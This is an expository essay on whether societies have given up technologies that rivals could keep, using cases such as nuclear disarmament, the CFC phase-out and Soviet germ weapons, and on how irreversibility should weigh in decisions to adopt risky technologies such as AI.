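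## Have societies given up technologies that rivals could keep?

Sweden's drivers went to some trouble to change sides of the road, but no other country gained from it. A government that gives up a weapon or a cheap industrial chemical must also worry that a rival that keeps it may end up stronger or richer. Many people conclude that relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology one has or could have, never lasts. Their view belongs to technological determinism, a family of theories in which technology follows its own course and shapes societies more than they shape it.

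### The case for inevitability

Bostrom (2009) proposes the boldest version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. He suggests that as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. In his view, if nobody funds the obvious route to a capability, researchers will reach it by another route, or general progress in instruments and theory will make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. If he is right, funding decisions affect only when people get a capability, not whether they do.

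Bostrom does not claim to have proved this. He allows that a technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. People could also go on doing research forever without developing the one technology that a capability requires. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, which outlines arguments on both sides, makes this more plausible by pointing out that new technologies are largely combinations of older ones, that the number of combinations is enormous, and that people explore them haphazardly. But the useful combinations may be few, and inventors may be able to reach them from many directions.

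The conjecture, even if true, is compatible with a great deal of restraint. It includes no date, and Bostrom accepts that people who obtain a capability may never use it. If every country could make nerve gas within a month and none did so for five hundred years, the conjecture would still hold.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a reason to expect people to use the technologies they can build, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Historians who study a single invention closely usually find that people could have designed it differently or rejected it. Dafoe thinks they may well be right at that scale, but that this freedom shrinks across many societies and long periods. A state that refuses a very useful technology falls behind its neighbours in wealth or arms. They may then conquer it or dictate to it, unless its rulers copy them in time. Either way, the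 surviving societies use the technology, even if nobody preferred that result.

Selection of this kind happens only when a technology gives a large advantage that nothing else provides, and rivals can exploit it without an agreement holding them all back. Where these conditions are missing, Dafoe's argument gives no reason to expect restraint to fail. Giving up a technology therefore tests the argument only when a serious rival kept it and stood to gain by it.

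### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that societies could partly lose the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, the usual example of why knowledge should be the hardest thing to give up. They distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody could, so people acquire it by working beside someone who has it or by trial and error. If bomb designers stop designing and train no successors, their tacit knowledge will be lost when they die. A later programme would then have to partly reinvent the weapon, even if it had the old documents.

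The explicit knowledge is certainly public, and the dispute is about how much that matters. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces the secret of the hydrogen bomb from the height of American secrecy to the internet and children's textbooks.

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie sets out the evidence for tacit knowledge at length, beginning with the first atomic bomb. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists understood most of the nuclear physics by the spring of 1943, but the engineering surprised them. To set off a plutonium bomb, they had to surround the core with high explosive that would squeeze it evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. They struggled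 to cast the explosive without cracks or bubbles, and in eighteen months they used more than 20,000 castings in tests and rejected many more.

Designers who worked at the American laboratories decades later told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they relied on judgment even with the fastest computers in the world. Their programs left out important parts of the physics, and they considered a prediction of a bomb's yield pretty good if it came within 25 percent. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write down everything a designer needed to know in a classified textbook and found that he could not. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

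If documents were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first. The dates below are MacKenzie's, and some are approximate.

| Country | Start | First explosion or weapon | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | First programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy at Los Alamos |
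| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some data on implosion that Soviet experts left behind |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unconfirmed reports of Israeli help |

The Soviet and British teams tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. The British team could list the bomb's components from memory, but no one on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they ended up filling gaps in their shaped explosives with adhesive tape. American officials say that Pakistan needed several years to master implosion even with a proven Chinese design.

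MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that these dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, an enormous industrial job, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Some of the designers had a motive to stress experience, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. The first test of every later national programme seems to have succeeded, which is odd if the skill is so hard to recreate. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had.

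An American experiment in the 1960s also counts partly against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. In under three years they produced an implosion design that the laboratory thought credible. But they never built anything, and when they wanted a test, they described it on paper and experienced designers calculated the result. The exercise therefore left out most of the workshop problems that had held up Los Alamos.

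None of this evidence concerns a programme that lapsed and then restarted. The closest example is Fogbank, the code name for a material in an American submarine warhead. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, almost everyone who knew the process had left and few records remained, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. A new plant repeated the old process, but the product came out wrong. Scientists eventually worked out that the material needed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role. The episode delayed the warhead's refurbishment by at least a year, even though the United States had remained a nuclear power throughout.

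Warheads also decay. Modern ones depend on tritium, a form of hydrogen, to strengthen the first stage of the explosion, and half of any stock of tritium decays in just over twelve years, according to *Wasting Assets* in the London Review of Books. A state that stopped making tritium would slowly lose the use of its most advanced weapons without dismantling any of them.

MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction. After a long gap, even a state with full records would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal, and if it had to make the plutonium or uranium afresh, other countries might notice in time. He does not estimate the delay, and the three to nine years in the table are a rough guide for a country that starts with nothing. Countries can now buy computers and machine tools that earlier programmes lacked. But Iraq bought a great deal of such equipment and still had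 no bomb in 1991, after some fifteen years, largely because it lacked skilled people, though an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 also set it back. A restarted programme would have one big advantage over the original, because everyone would know that the bomb works. If the state already had fissile material, nobody could safely promise that rebuilding would take years.

No country has tested this by letting its designers retire. The closest the great powers came was in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who see those years as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly. The United States wanted inspections in place before it destroyed its bombs, but the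 Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the plan, the United States would also still have had the only people who had ever built an atomic bomb. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, that was a real advantage that no treaty could have shared with other countries.

### South Africa takes its weapons apart

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990. Technicians melted down the uranium parts, and officials shredded the design documents. The government joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had to check a disarmament that no outsider had seen. They compared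 the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium in store and found no sign that any was missing.

Only South Africa could have cheated, by hiding material. Its neighbours had no nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under a 1988 agreement, the Soviet Union had lost interest in the region, and the bombs had made it harder to end the country's isolation. De Klerk's government was also preparing to share power with its opponents and may not have wanted to leave them an arsenal. South Africa had so little to lose by disarming that its decision is weak evidence against Dafoe's argument.

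South Africa's disarmament was also easier to reverse than the shredded documents suggest. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state makes disarmament hard to undo by dismantling everything around the weapons, including the materials, the skills, the institutions and the meaning that people attach to the bomb. South Africa dissolved the institutions and let the skills lapse, but it kept its enriched uranium, more than 200 kilograms, under international inspection. Its bombs were of the simplest type, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, so a new team would not need to master implosion. The programme took eight years to produce its first weapon, and a government willing to expel the inspectors could probably build one again in far less time.

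Ukraine is a harder test, because its rival, Russia, kept its own weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow held the launch codes. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent all of them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It isn't clear that Ukraine could have taken control of the warheads or maintained them, or that they would have protected it. But this is the kind of danger Dafoe describes. Ukraine has no plant for enriching uranium or building warheads, so it would need years to make a weapon now.

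### The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer

The best example of societies ceasing to deploy a technology is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Factories were then making around a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

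The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it within a few years, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty's members have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. The ozone layer is taking longer to recover because the most common CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

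Any country with a chemical industry could have gone on making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The negotiators had thought of that. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries for the cost of converting their factories. But substitutes probably mattered at least as much. DuPont, the largest producer, had been working on replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would leave the CFC business. Once a refrigerator with another gas worked about as well, a rival who kept CFCs gained very little. (Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.)

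Someone did break the treaty's ban on CFCs. In 2018 American scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later another team used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China, where factories were apparently making the gas for foam. The Chinese authorities acted, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Restarting production had evidently been easy, and a competent chemical company could probably do it within months. The factories were stopped because of air sampling, which the treaty's negotiators had not designed as an inspection system and which needed no one's permission.

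### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Germ weapons are the standard example of a ban that failed. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it, and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had only suspicions about the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

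The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The Soviet programme never stopped, and it kept factories in reserve for wartime production. Any state with stored strains and trained staff could probably produce a crude weapon within months.

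Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, argues in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies. He adds that governments will do things that others consider unethical if they think they can keep them secret, and the best example he can think of is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Secrecy did defeat the treaty banning these weapons. But people who cite this history against bans tend to leave out that the United States gave up biological weapons and did not return to them after the Soviet Union built the largest such programme in history.

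This is the most informative case here by the test that follows from Dafoe's argument. The United States seems to have lost nothing by its decision, most likely because it had nuclear weapons, which deter more reliably than germs do. Ignorance also helped the decision last, since American leaders might have reversed it had they known in 1975 about the Soviet cheating they learned of in 1989. The Soviet leadership seems to have believed, falsely, that the Americans were cheating too, and nobody could check whether they were.

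### Did Japan give up the gun?

The oldest case people cite is also the least reliable. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technological restraint by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous. Portuguese traders brought muskets in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them by the thousand. In Perrin's account, the warrior class then turned against a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, and Japan went back to swords.

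Historians of Japan object that there was no such ban. The shoguns restricted and licensed the making of guns, and lords kept muskets in their armouries throughout. In a 2009 study, David Howell showed that guns were common in the countryside, where peasants used them as farm tools to drive off boar and deer. Armies stopped improving their firearms mainly because they stopped fighting. The civil wars were over by 1615, the last large rebellion ended in 1638, and no foreign power seriously threatened the country for two centuries.

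A lord who wanted to rebel could have built up his own guns, so the shogunate kept gun registers and made lords leave their families in its capital. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1868 its armies were fighting a civil war with modern rifles, many of them imported. This fits Dafoe's argument better than Perrin's, because Japan's military technology stood still while the country was sheltered and advanced quickly once that shelter ended. But Japan should no longer be counted as an example of renunciation.

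### How common is restraint?

The surveys contain many other examples, so one bad one does not discredit them. According to Verfassungsblog, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. In a sense, those states gave up the bomb while the great powers kept it. But only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, so nearly all of the abandoned programmes ended before there was anything to dismantle, and some had hardly begun. Several of the states could also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Maas later counted about 160 candidates in his wider list of delayed, abandoned or unbuilt technologies, and said many needed much more analysis.

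AI Impacts uses a stricter standard in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if an actor expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group has investigated three cases, including civil nuclear power, which some countries have restricted or banned, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but researchers didn't run one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several through the usual route.

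The remaining case is geoengineering, specifically spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefits by mid-century at $1–10 trillion a year worldwide, with at least tens of billions a year for a large country. Large countries have not done it because they don't know that the risks are small. This uncertainty persists partly because most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes funding hard to get, and because some environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Restraint of this sort sustains itself, because a technology can't become safe enough to use without being tested.

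Korzekwa's own main doubt is whether anybody was really tempted. A vaccine maker would not have earned all the money that getting vaccines sooner would have saved the world, and each country would get only a fraction of the benefits of a cooler planet. If the gains go mostly to other people, holding back does not leave a country behind its rivals, and the pressure in Dafoe's argument is weak. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and various weapons as other possible cases, where the temptation may have been stronger, but the group has not investigated them.

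These lists can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching what others had written, which is a sensible way to find examples but doesn't show how many cases there were in total. The total is hard to know because a technology that nobody builds leaves few traces. Suppose that governments were tempted to build 100 technologies and held back from 50. If historians have recorded 45 of the 50 that went ahead but only 10 of the 50 that did not, restraint will appear to have worked 18 percent of the time instead of half the time. Maas thinks that memory is skewed in this way. The arms races are well known, but few people have heard of projects like the American plan in the early Cold War for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust.

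Surveys can also overcount restraint by including projects that were dropped simply because they were bad ideas. Maas's survey includes nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains, and it attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, though poor batteries would explain much of it. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish. Secret violations also look like restraint until someone exposes them, so a survey in 1975 would have counted the Soviet Union among the states that had given up germ weapons. Bans still in force could also fail later. The lists are enough to refute the claim that states never give up a technology with military or commercial value, but not to estimate how often they do.

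### Stopping without forgetting

None of these societies forgot the technology it had given up. Societies have completely forgotten technologies, but by accident and when few people knew the secret. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that it was eventually lost. A modern state that gives up a technology has to keep to that decision while many people still know how to start again.

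Whether it can do so depends on how long a restart takes compared with how long others need to notice and respond. The margin is narrow for South Africa's uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, because turning it into a weapon's core might take only weeks. Scientists took about five years to notice the new CFC emissions, but the delay did little harm because ozone loss builds up slowly. Outsiders took nearly two decades to learn the size of the Soviet germ programme, whose factories could have filled weapons within months. The world was protected during that time because Soviet leaders had no good use for the weapons.

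The unlearning that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe would help by lengthening a restart, even if it were only partial. If rebuilding an arsenal takes five years instead of one, inspectors who visit once a year have several chances to catch it. But inspectors need to know what to look for, and the team that checked South Africa's account included weapons specialists from states that still had the bomb. If weapons designers everywhere retired without successors, a restart would take longer, but fewer people would be able to recognise one.

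## How should irreversibility count in the decision to go ahead?

When manufacturers began selling CFCs around 1930, any government could easily have stopped them, but nobody knew of a reason to. By the time two chemists found one in 1974, the gases were in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this pattern was typical. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

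Changing an established technology can be expensive and slow without being impossible, so the dilemma leaves room for choices that keep the cost down. Collingridge's best-known remedy is to prefer decisions that people can correct, which means continually looking for mistakes and choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to fix. Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new plant. It can order one large reactor, which takes ten years to build, or add small gas turbines a few at a time. If demand stops growing after three years, the company can stop ordering turbines, but if it chose the reactor, it is left with a partly built plant.

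Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Besides correctability, his remedies included keeping several technical options alive, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when the forecasts behind them are wrong, and making experts less dogmatic. In answer to the ignorance half of the dilemma, he argued that people may know nothing about a particular new machine but enough about its class, such as very large plants that need specialised infrastructure, to avoid the biggest mistakes.

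Genus and Stirling also stress that Collingridge wanted to move control of technology from the firms and agencies already in charge to people who usually have no say. This matters for correctability because even a mistake that is easy to correct can persist if those with the power to correct it benefit from it.

Flexibility has disadvantages, however. Small turbines may produce more expensive electricity than a large plant, and a society that waits for more information goes without the technology in the meantime. A list of remedies doesn't show how far these disadvantages are worth accepting.

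### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a way to calculate how much irreversibility should count in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that people could develop now or later but could not return to its natural state. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, developing it now means the new information will arrive too late to use. An ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out this loss. Economists call what is lost quasi-option value, the value of what people will learn if they put off an irreversible step.

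Suppose a government can adopt a technology now or in five years' time. Early adoption brings a gain of 10 during those five years. After that, there is a 70 percent chance that the technology proves harmless and brings a gain of 40, and a 30 percent chance that it proves harmful and brings a loss of 80. The government cares only about the average result.

| What the government does | Calculation | Average result |
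|---|---|---|
| Adopts now and can never reverse | 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 80 | 14 |
| Waits, learns the truth, adopts only if harmless | 0.7 × 40 | 28 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then adopts | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 80 | 4 |
| Adopts now and can reverse for nothing if harmful | 10 + 0.7 × 40 | 38 |

A government that ignored the possibility of learning would value adopting now at 14 and waiting at 4, so it would adopt at once. But if five years of study will settle the question, waiting is worth 28. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 28 − 4 = 24. Including it turns an advantage of 10 for immediate adoption into a disadvantage of 14, without assuming any aversion to risk.

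The case for waiting doesn't require strict irreversibility either. Let c be the revoking cost, the cost of undoing the adoption. The government pays it only if the technology proves harmful, so adopting now is worth 38 − 0.3c, which beats waiting only when c is below about 33. At a cost of 50, the government would certainly reverse a harmful technology, since 50 is less than 80, but it should still have waited. Suppose it could set up an institution in advance, with a fund and a trained team, that would cut the cost from 50 to 20 without making the technology any less dangerous. Adopting now would then be worth 32, and the right decision would change from waiting to going ahead, as long as the preparations cost less than 4.

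If the government learns nothing by waiting, the argument for delay fails. The government gives up the early gain of 10, faces the same gamble five years later, and ends with 4 instead of 14. If the five years of study would catch a harmful technology only some of the time, waiting is worth 4 plus 24 times the chance of catching it, so it is better than irreversible adoption when that chance is above about 42 percent. Anyone who proposes a delay on these grounds therefore has to say who will study what in the meantime, and how likely they are to find the harm if it exists.

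### Adopting a technology that might bring disaster

Real governments can also spread a technology gradually, and Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how gradually they should do it. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster and could serve every sector, but at some unknown date it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If that happens, only some of the sectors that have adopted it will be able to go back to the old technology.

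Society starts with a belief μ that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives at a constant rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster lowers this belief, multiplying the odds, μ ÷ (1 − μ), by e^(−λ). With a starting belief of 20 percent and a λ of 0.05, twenty years without a disaster lower the belief to 8.4 percent.

Let N and O be what a sector produces with the new and the old technology. If the new technology suits all sectors equally, a planner who wants the best average outcome should adopt it in a sector when

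N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − gO) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gN)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with it. η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, δ is the damage in a stuck sector as a multiple of its output, ρ is the planner's discount rate, and gO and gN are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The square brackets contain everything a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the amount by which damage exceeds new output.

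In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, the future is discounted at 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally good. After a disaster, half of adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They got the 20 percent starting belief by doubling the median answer, about 10 percent, in a survey of AI experts on existential risk, to include lesser disasters. The table shows the results of their rule with these values, as long as no disaster has happened.

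| Year | Belief in a disaster | Sectors adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, is very slow for decades, and then speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. One reason for the difference is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector that can't stop using it loses more. Another is that when a technology grows nearly as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay hardly reduces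 the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The chance of being stuck, η, and the believed probability of a disaster, μ, enter the rule only as a product, so halving either one justifies the same amount of adoption. In the slower-growing case, adoption finishes in about 43 years if half of the sectors would be stuck, about 34 years if a quarter would be, and about 15 years if one in twenty would be. A government that can make sectors keep their old methods in working order can therefore bring the benefits forward by decades, if doing so costs little. The model takes η as given and does not include that cost.

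Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. If a firm's own loss is the square root of the loss to society, all sectors adopt after about 31 and 40 years in the two cases, compared with 43 and 59. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the social media platforms that carry it. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both faults, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector's damage. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest instead letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date.

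The length of these delays depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so waiting does not slow its improvement. Aircraft and reactors, by contrast, got better because people operated them. Second, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the case with slower-growing technology, no sector adopts it for the first 18 years, yet people become steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread.

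### Learning by using

The Toronto economist Joshua Gans challenges the second assumption, which he calls "lab learning", in a reply titled *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His two-period model assumes instead that harm shows up only in use. If a technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so the chance is zero if nobody uses it.

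Suppose first that adoption is freely reversible, that use brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 3 per period. A government that could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below one third. If full adoption reveals the truth and the two periods count equally, it should adopt at any chance up to one half. At one half it expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and to gain 0.5 in the second, when it continues only if the technology is safe. (The general formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript has a wrong sign, and in this example it would approve adoption even if harm were almost certain.)

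The answer is less simple when adoption is irreversible. If the government in the earlier example adopts the technology in a share s of the economy, cannot undo that adoption, and discovers any harm with probability s, its average result is 4 + 34s − 24s². This is highest, at about 16, when s is about 71 percent. Without the chance to learn, the government would adopt everywhere and receive 14 on average. If the probability of harm rises from 30 to 45 percent, adopting everywhere would lose 4 on average, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse. But adopting in about 64 percent of the economy would gain 0.7 on average, because what the government learns there can justify adopting in the rest. Gans finds more generally that when adoption is irreversible and people learn by using a technology, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder.

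Those shares are large only because the model ties the chance of discovery so closely to the scale of use. If a trial in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth 26.6 in the original example, almost as much as waiting for the laboratory's result. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans accordingly recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing development.

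The first vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, shows both kinds of learning. American regulators licensed RotaShield in August 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, too few to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The danger became clear only after doctors had given the vaccine to several hundred thousand infants and, within a year, reports of the same complication had accumulated. The risk turned out to be roughly one in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants before licensing, which was large enough to look for the same problem, so how much people learn before release depends partly on how much they are willing to spend.

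Gans thinks that laboratory tests reveal least when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A test can show whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but not what schools and pupils will be like after using one for ten years. This is plausible, and it weakens the case for long delays in areas such as education. He also wants governments to fund alternative designs that the market neglects, since a regulator who discovers harm needs something to switch to. Collingridge's advice to keep options open had the same purpose.

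Learning by use works only if the harm appears while someone can still act on it. Cars burned leaded petrol for half a century before governments began to remove the lead, partly because a slight loss of ability across a whole population is hard to see. If nobody survives a catastrophe, there is no one left to learn from it. In Gans's reversible case, full adoption always reveals the harm after one period, in time for the planner to stop. That assumption fits a faulty product or a wave of fraud much better than a disaster that arrives all at once.

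### When delay cannot be undone either

The quasi-option value in the first example, 24, is also the most that the government should give up to wait. If early use were worth 30 instead of 10, irreversible adoption would bring 34 and waiting would still bring 28. Forgoing the early gain is as irreversible as anything else in the calculation, because nobody can go back and collect it.

Sometimes the early gain is lives saved. When the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield, rotavirus was killing a few dozen children a year in the United States and about half a million worldwide, nearly all of them in poorer countries. Replacements went on sale in Europe and the United States in 2006 and reached most poor countries later. The withdrawal was easy to defend to American parents, but in a country where rotavirus killed one child in every few hundred, a vaccine that prevented even a quarter of those deaths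 would have saved many more children than it injured. RotaShield might have worked less well there, and nobody had arranged to supply it on that scale. But the deaths from rotavirus were as irreversible as any injury from the vaccine, and the people who bore that loss had hardly any part in the decision.

Precautions can have sunk costs too. A power company that fits equipment to capture carbon dioxide cannot resell it if climate change turns out to be mild. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur (2009) model this irreversibility together with that of pollution. The risk of lasting pollution favours acting early, while the risk of wasted investment favours waiting. When controls were cheap, the best level of pollution was higher than it would have been if nothing were irreversible, but with the values they considered realistic, it was lower. Several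 earlier studies had concluded that the cost of useless controls should usually weigh more, so economic theory alone does not settle the matter. Pausing a technology can also lead to a loss of skills. A country that closes its reactor industry for ten years while it studies the risks may have trouble starting again, as the makers of Fogbank did.

Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against treating precaution as the safe choice. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator that must block anything that might cause serious harm must block a new drug because of its side effects, but it must also avoid delaying the drug's approval because patients may die waiting. He says people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein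 still thinks irreversibility matters, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended a narrower principle based on option value. How much a society should give up to keep a choice open depends on the size and likelihood of the loss and on the burdens of the precaution, including any irreversible losses it causes.

This works well for most drugs, dams and power plants. It is less helpful when one of the possible losses is different in kind, Sunstein's other conception of irreversible harm. Thousands of people may die if a useful medicine is delayed by a year, and no later success makes up for that to them. But a government can end the delay once it sees the mistake, which prevents further deaths from it. If people become extinct, nobody is left to correct the decision. A delay usually meets Bergen's first condition, because society can stop it, but fails the second, because society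 cannot undo its effects; extinction fails both. This difference is a good reason to weigh the two losses differently even when the expected number of deaths is similar. It does not make every delay worthwhile, and it does not apply when people could repair the feared disaster.

Governments also can't always end a delay as easily as they began it. A delay can hold back the tests that would justify ending it, as with reflecting sunlight. A government that wants its delay to stay reversible could decide in advance when it will end and which tests must take place before then.

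### Rules for officials who may judge badly

The planners in these models update their beliefs perfectly and stay in office forever. Real officials are replaced, and a new minister may pay little attention to what her predecessors learned. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) ask whether a constitution should limit what such officials can do.

In one model, an activity such as burning fossil fuel brings benefits now and adds to a stock. Once the stock passes a tipping point, catastrophe may strike at any moment. Nobody knows whether society crossed that point at the very beginning or has yet to reach it. The longer society goes without a catastrophe, the more likely it is that the point still lies ahead. But each official holds office only briefly and ignores this evidence, starting from the same fixed belief about the tipping point.

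Officials who overestimate the chance that society has already crossed the tipping point see less to gain from staying below it, so they take too much risk and burn more. A cap on early activity then helps, at least when the possible tipping point ahead is either quite near or quite far away. Officials who are too confident that the tipping point still lies ahead can hold back more than they should, and a minimum level of activity may then work better than a cap.

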